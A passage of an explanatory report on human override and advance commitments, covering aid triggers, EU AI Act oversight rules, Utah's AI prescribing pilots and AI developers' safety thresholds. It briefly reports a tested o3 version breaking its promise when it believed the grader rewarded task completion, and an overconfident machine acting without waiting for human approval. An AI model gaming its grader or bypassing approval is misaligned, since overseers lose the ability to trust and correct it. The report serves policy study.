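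Reviewing the riskiest cases first raised that share to 91.7% with no extra reviewers. Reviewers also seemed to catch more unequal outcomes, but the sample was too small to be sure. The main comparison used only 70 unequal pairs and one model. Even so, an agency could easily have its reviewers check refusals of aid and unusual decisions first.

### What a capable system might have noticed in Malawi

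The best argument for replacing a fixed trigger with a more capable system is that a fixed trigger cannot detect when its assumptions no longer hold. In Malawi, a system that compared the government's seed records with the drought model's settings could have detected the mismatch in maize types before the rains failed.

A more capable AI system could have run the drought model with both types of maize, reported that the choice between them could decide whether Malawi was paid, and asked for a survey of what farmers had planted, months before a researcher did one. It could also have told officials how confident it was and what evidence would change its conclusion, which the drought model could not do.

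Some evidence suggests that language models can use information that older methods handle badly. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) found that they substantially outperformed traditional machine learning at sorting emergency patients by urgency, particularly when they could look up similar past cases. However, the same models favoured some demographic groups. Sorting patients is also a different task from checking an insurance model's results, and the kidney experiments suggest that a system may need specific training before it will report uncertainty.

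Testing a current model on the Malawi case would prove little, because its training data probably includes accounts of what went wrong. A fairer test would use an invented country, or the coming season in a real country, and measure how often the system found real mistakes and how often it raised false alarms.

The agent's warnings, like farmers' complaints under an audit rule, would not have to be very reliable if they led only to a ground check. In the earlier drought example, paying late after a missed drought brought a net gain of $5 million. If a check costs $200,000 and is accurate, the agency gains on average as long as more than one warning in 25 reveals a missed drought. The agent would need access to records and someone to send its questions to, but not the power to release or withhold money.

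## How do current AI rules handle override and advance commitment?

If an aid agency let an AI agent release money in December 2026, few rules in force would govern when a person may overrule the agent. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act, but they do not apply yet.

### What the EU will require

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those used for the sensitive purposes listed in its Annex III. Article 14 covers human oversight of these systems. Under the official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a developer must build the system so that the people overseeing it can:

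- understand its limits and interpret its output
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, known as automation bias
- decide in any particular situation to disregard, override or reverse what it produces
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state"

The rules therefore give overseers the ability to override but no guidance on when to use it, much like the Red Cross escape clauses that lack clear terms. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that lawmakers are relying on oversight without evidence that it works. That claim is too broad, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that human involvement helps when people are better at the task than the AI, but Article 14 requires oversight whether or not they are better.

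The stop button also works better for some machines than others. A factory robot is usually safe when it stands still. If an official stops a system that pays benefits, families go without money, so stopping it is an override to withhold. A safe state for such a system might be to repeat last month's payments until someone finds the fault.

### Which aid decisions would count as high-risk?

Point 5(a) of Annex III covers AI that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge whether individuals qualify for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. According to *Recital 58* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers singled out these systems because applicants usually depend on the assistance and are in a weak position relative to the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret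 the point broadly to include systems that calculate how much a person receives.

The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of high-risk systems, including one that ranks applicants for social housing by urgency and one that only flags suspicious claims for an official to investigate. It lists a tool that translates applications as exempt because the tool does not affect the result.

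Point 5(d) of the list covers the dispatch of emergency services, and the Commission's examples resemble disaster triggers. An AI system that predicts the path of a wildfire and automatically sends out firefighters is high-risk, while one that only forecasts fires or floods is outside the list. A system that helps decide where to station firefighters beforehand is exempt, provided analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm its assessment.

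Most humanitarian triggers would probably fall outside the Act's high-risk rules. A fixed rainfall threshold is unlikely to count as AI, because people wrote the whole rule. The Philippine typhoon model uses machine learning, but it predicts damage to municipalities and does not assess anyone's eligibility, and the aid it triggered was not an emergency first response service. So the UN's 2021 plan, which made payment automatic, would probably not have been high-risk even inside the EU. Yet a chatbot that advises an official on the law in one person's claim for care benefits would be high-risk. The Act protects individuals from wrong decisions about them, but a faulty index can deprive a whole district of aid without assessing any individual.

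The rules for Annex III systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them in an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. *Digital Omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that they now apply from 2 December 2027. One reason for the delay was that two standards bodies could not meet the European Commission's August 2025 deadline for technical standards.

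Systems intended for public authorities have even longer, until 2 August 2030 at the latest, to comply, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. This deadline matters mainly for systems already in use. The Commission's guidelines could still change. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* notes that the draft is not binding and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

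### Are aid agencies outside the EU covered?

The EU's AI Act does not cover most humanitarian trigger systems. Reed Smith's *Overview over territorial Scope of the AI Act* explains that the Act applies to organisations in the EU that use AI, and to those elsewhere if the output is used in the EU. The Act therefore does not apply to an American charity that uses flood forecasts to send cash to Nigerian villages.

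The Netherlands Red Cross's data team, 510, falls within the Act's territorial scope even when it works on Philippine typhoons. But point 5(a) applies only to public authorities and those acting for them, and a Red Cross society running its own programme may be neither. The draft guidelines also discuss benefits that EU member states provide, and leave it unclear whether foreign aid counts. The body most likely to be covered is the EU's own humanitarian department, because the guidelines treat EU institutions as public authorities.

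The World Food Programme, a UN agency, has its headquarters in Rome, inside the EU. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* shows that the Act exempts some international organisations, but only when they use AI for cooperation on law enforcement and justice, so an aid agency has no general exemption. But treaties protect UN bodies from national courts, so an Italian regulator could do little if the agency ignored the Act.

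### Utah's pilot loosens oversight in stages

Utah has gone further than the EU in letting AI act without prior approval, though only in small trials. It signs temporary agreements that relax particular state rules for companies while officials monitor the results. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The system can prescribe only approved topical treatments and does not handle severe cases, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

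In Utah's AI prescribing pilot, the physician's role shrinks in three stages, according to the hospital trade magazine article *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026).

| Patients | What a physician does | Can the physician stop a bad prescription in time? |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Yes |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards | Not before it is issued |
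| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Not before it is issued, and will never see most of them |

This resembles how a cautious employer trains new staff, and it uses scarce doctors sensibly. But the early stages are too short to detect rare errors. If physicians found no serious mistake in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could be as high as 0.6%. (At higher rates, the chance of seeing no errors would be below 5%.) Weekly samples are slower still. If 1% of prescriptions were seriously wrong and a physician checked 20 a week, the sample would include a bad one in only about 18% of weeks.

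That may be good enough for acne cream. The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations, and a poor choice of cream seldom does lasting harm. Using the same three stages in a drought programme would be far riskier, because one wrong decision could affect thousands of families, and it might take decades to see even 100 droughts.

In an earlier Utah pilot, a company called Doctronic used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. The state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot in April 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The campaign group Public Citizen also objected, arguing in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that renewals should not be treated as low-risk paperwork because they can require judgment about side effects or overdue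 tests. Officials pointed out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. The board had only an advisory role, and the pilot continued.

On 24 November Utah officials published a draft law that is stricter about oversight. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a review counts as "meaningful" only if a clinician looks at the specific output for the specific patient before the patient receives it, and has the power to change it. The draft excludes sample checks, checks made afterwards, arrangements in which the system goes ahead unless someone stops it, and reviews by clinicians with too little time or information.

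By that standard, the last two stages of the acne pilot have no meaningful review, and they could continue only because the company has an agreement with the state. The draft also addresses the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many parties are involved. If a system acts before a clinician has checked its decision, everyone with the practical ability to configure, direct or disable it can be sued as a doctor can, and a patient can recover full damages from any one of them. A family that lost its home to Typhoon Rai had no comparable claim against the four or five organisations behind the model.

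### Rules addressed to the model

Utah regulates the people and companies around an AI system, while Microsoft is trying to put similar rules into the model itself. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, described in THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires a model to accept shutdown, and to fail at its task if it can succeed only by working around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revised version to guide development from 2027.

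The Utah pilot moves towards less prior approval as experience accumulates, while Microsoft's ranking stays the same however well the model performs. A fixed ranking avoids a weakness in the off-switch game, where an overconfident machine will act without waiting. A model that followed the code would wait even when its confidence was high. The drawback is that the person may be slow or wrong. If a typhoon is a day away and the official who must approve the payment cannot be reached, a model that follows the code will fail at the task and the families will get nothing.

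Written instructions also do not guarantee the behaviour they describe. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested usually broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task. If Microsoft's graders score completed tasks and rarely detect broken rules, training could teach the opposite of what the code requires.

In November 2026, a wider argument about human control broke out among AI companies. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming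 Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He thinks AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and he distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

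All the named executives publicly favour human control, so their open disagreement is narrower than the headlines suggest. Amodei's distinction is useful, but aid triggers are hard to place on either side of it. A car completes a task by taking a passenger where the passenger chose to go. A typhoon model also completes a task, but the people who set its threshold have decided which towns are damaged enough to help. If they leave that decision to the system, its task includes a small amount of governing.

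### Thresholds that developers write for themselves

AI developers have also written triggers for their own conduct. They test a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and use its performance as the index. If the result crosses a threshold, the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards, whereas a humanitarian trigger releases money.

Holden Karnofsky described the general form of an advance commitment on AI in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). If a model has a certain capability, its developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay development or release until they are ready. People who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. Donors and governments can similarly agree on a drought threshold without agreeing on next year's weather.

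The case for setting thresholds early is also similar, because a company with a finished model and rivals close behind will be tempted to decide that the risk is acceptable. But in a drought an aid agency pays out money it has already set aside, while a developer that obeys its own threshold may lose sales. The developer is in a similar position to the reinsurers who helped write the pandemic bond criteria, except that it usually also runs the tests that determine whether the threshold has been met.

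The largest developers revised their frameworks several times in 2025 and 2026. These are some of the changes to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Date | Developer | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, but must acknowledge this publicly |
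| May 2025 | Anthropic | Narrowed the protection against theft by insiders in one of its security standards, about a week before the standard took effect |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Gave up its commitment to hold back more capable models, whatever rivals did, if its safeguards were not ready |

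Google DeepMind's change broadened its framework, so revisions do not always weaken commitments. Developers wrote the first versions for models that did not yet exist, and some details were bound to be wrong. Anthropic defended its 2026 revision by arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, supported the change.

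The argument has some force, because a developer that stops alone bears the whole loss and removes only part of the danger, like a donor that pays early for everyone. But competition was already intense when the company made the commitment. A promise to act regardless of rivals is most valuable when rivals do not act, which is also when it is hardest to keep. A developer can also amend its framework without the kind of legislative vote that abolished Mexico's FONDEN.

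### Observed or expected?

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which could make later models arrive faster than anyone can check them. The threshold is met if the speed-up is either observed or expected, so it combines an observed-index trigger with a forecast trigger. On 10 November 2026, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

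Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

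The two statements could both be true, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and research also involves vague problems on which AI may help less. Still, METR had found evidence of acceleration in models that already existed, while Anthropic presented its threshold as met on the basis of a forecast. Outsiders cannot easily settle the difference, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers speed up too.

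It makes sense for Anthropic, like an aid agency, to act on a forecast, because a developer that waits for proof might not get it before the next model arrives. Anthropic had done something similar in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before establishing that the model needed them. But early warning helps only if it leads to action. The Honduran forecast triggered the release of $4 million, but since February 2026, crossing a threshold has not by itself obliged Anthropic to hold back its next model.

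The filing makes the company accountable to investors, who can sue over a materially false statement in it, which they could not easily do over one in a blog post. But securities law is designed to protect investors' money, and does not cover the risks to everyone else that the threshold exists to address.

### Who drafts, who judges and who can amend?

| Rule | Who drafts | Who judges | Who can amend |
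|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, benefit systems | EU lawmakers | The developer first, national authorities later | EU lawmakers |
| Utah acne pilot | The company and state officials | Physicians, with state oversight | The company and state officials together |
| Developers' thresholds | The developer | The developer, with some outside review | The developer |
| Pandemic bonds | The World Bank, WHO, reinsurers and a modelling firm | The modelling firm | Nobody alone, once investors had bought them |

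Utah has the most balanced arrangement for amendments. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), either the company or the office's director can propose a change to the safety protocol, but all the parties must sign it. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the profession must also join any agreement, so the office cannot grant one alone. Oversight of the pilot is less independent, because Nolla Health's chief medical advisor is also on the team of physicians overseeing it.

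Aid agencies have learned from failures at each of these points, and five of their safeguards could be applied to the AI rules.

### An outside judge

For most Annex III uses, including benefits, developers will assess their own compliance with the EU Act and won't need outside approval before selling the system. Utah's agreement provides for outside auditors vetted by the state, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the October pilots have independent evaluators. Two members of Congress released a draft bill in June 2026 that would require developers to have plans for catastrophic risks and to let outside auditors check that they follow those plans, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker*.

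An outside judge has to apply the rule as written, even a bad one, as AIR did with the pandemic bonds. A judge of AI systems also depends on the developer for access. METR could see Anthropic's internal data but could not show the public most of what mattered. An auditor would be more useful if it had the power to criticise the threshold itself and to report when a company withholds evidence.

### A right to demand an audit

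EU law gives people a weaker safeguard than the audit rule in the Tanzanian insurance contract. Once the high-risk rules apply, someone affected by a decision will be able to ask for an explanation of the AI's role and complain to a regulator, but the complaint will not force anyone to check the facts. Existing data protection law lets people contest some fully automated decisions and have a human review them. In Utah, the company may not use its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm, so patients can sue, but only after they have been injured.

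Audits could become unmanageable for a system that decides quickly. If an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, 2% of people complain and each check takes three hours, the agency needs about eight full-time staff to handle complaints. AI also lets people write complaints with almost no effort. The Tanzanian rule limits audits by requiring many farmers to complain, which works when a whole village has suffered the same drought but would not help one family that an AI agent had wrongly refused.

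The difficulty is greater for developers' thresholds because a dangerous model may not yet have done any damage that people can inspect, whereas farmers can point to a ruined crop. Employees and outside researchers are most likely to know that a test was faulty, so a right to demand a new test would have to belong to them.

### Costly and recorded overrides

Article 14 lets an overseer reverse the system's output without giving a reason. This protects a worried official from having to defend the decision, but it may also mean that nobody learns how often such decisions are right. Keeping a written record of reversals would take little effort.

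Making overrides more difficult is harder to defend, because the person may already be too strongly discouraged from overriding. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and was being sued.

| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
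| An AI had flagged it, but half of its flags were false alarms | 48.8% |

A radiologist who expects extra blame for overriding the AI has a reason to follow it even when it seems wrong. Publishing the system's error rate seems to remove that extra blame, and is a better remedy than exempting doctors from all blame.

A developer that loosens its own framework is also overriding a rule, and this is usually too easy to do. OpenAI's promise of public acknowledgement makes it slightly harder. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with their reasons. The draft federal bill would override state laws on AI model development, which could include SB 53.

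A sensible rule might make it easy to stop an AI system and hard to weaken its safeguards. Aid agencies could not simply copy it, because stopping a payment can be more dangerous than making it. They would have to decide for each programme whether it is worse to stop a payment wrongly or to make one wrongly, and make the choice that risks the worse mistake harder to take.

### Scheduled revision

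Utah's agreement ends after 12 months, so the parties must review the results before they extend it. In the EU, the Commission must consider every year whether the list of high-risk uses needs to change. Developers can revise their frameworks whenever they like, including just before a threshold would bind them. EU lawmakers also changed their own timetable six days before the rules were due to apply. They did this through public legislation and could cite the missing standards as a reason, but companies that had prepared on time gained little from doing so.

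Progress in AI may be too fast for a fixed schedule. If METR is right that the pace of improvement has doubled at one leading company, a threshold set in January could be obsolete by the summer. As a rough guide, the earlier formula for retraining a model implies that if a rule becomes outdated twice as fast, the best interval between revisions shortens by only about 30%, because each revision takes resources. A two-year cycle would become about 17 months.

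That assumes steady change. A sudden jump in capability, like the rapid strengthening of a typhoon, could come right after a revision. The parties could allow emergency changes that make a safeguard stricter at any time, and leave changes that loosen it until the scheduled date. But a safeguard that turns out to block harmless and valuable work would then stay in place until that date.

### A second route to help

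OCHA's Philippine plan now has a second trigger, and governments can still apply for an ordinary emergency grant when a trigger is not met. Utah patients can see a doctor if the acne system turns them away. Article 14 does not require a similar alternative for families who are refused benefits. An official may override the refusal, but the family has to get the official's attention first.

Anthropic's threshold is met if the company either observes or expects a dangerous speed-up. If tests fail to detect the speed-up, the company can still act on its forecast.

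A second route to payment reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose a drought trigger misses 20% of droughts and pays in 13% of seasons without drought. A backup misses half of all droughts and pays in 5% of seasons without drought. If their errors are independent, the two together miss 10% of droughts but pay in 17% of seasons without drought. Someone has to fund the extra payments, and designers may also put less effort into fixing the first trigger once a backup exists.

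The errors are unlikely to be independent in practice. If both routes use the same storm forecast, they will often fail on the same day. Similarly, a developer's tests and forecasts will often fail together if one team produces both.
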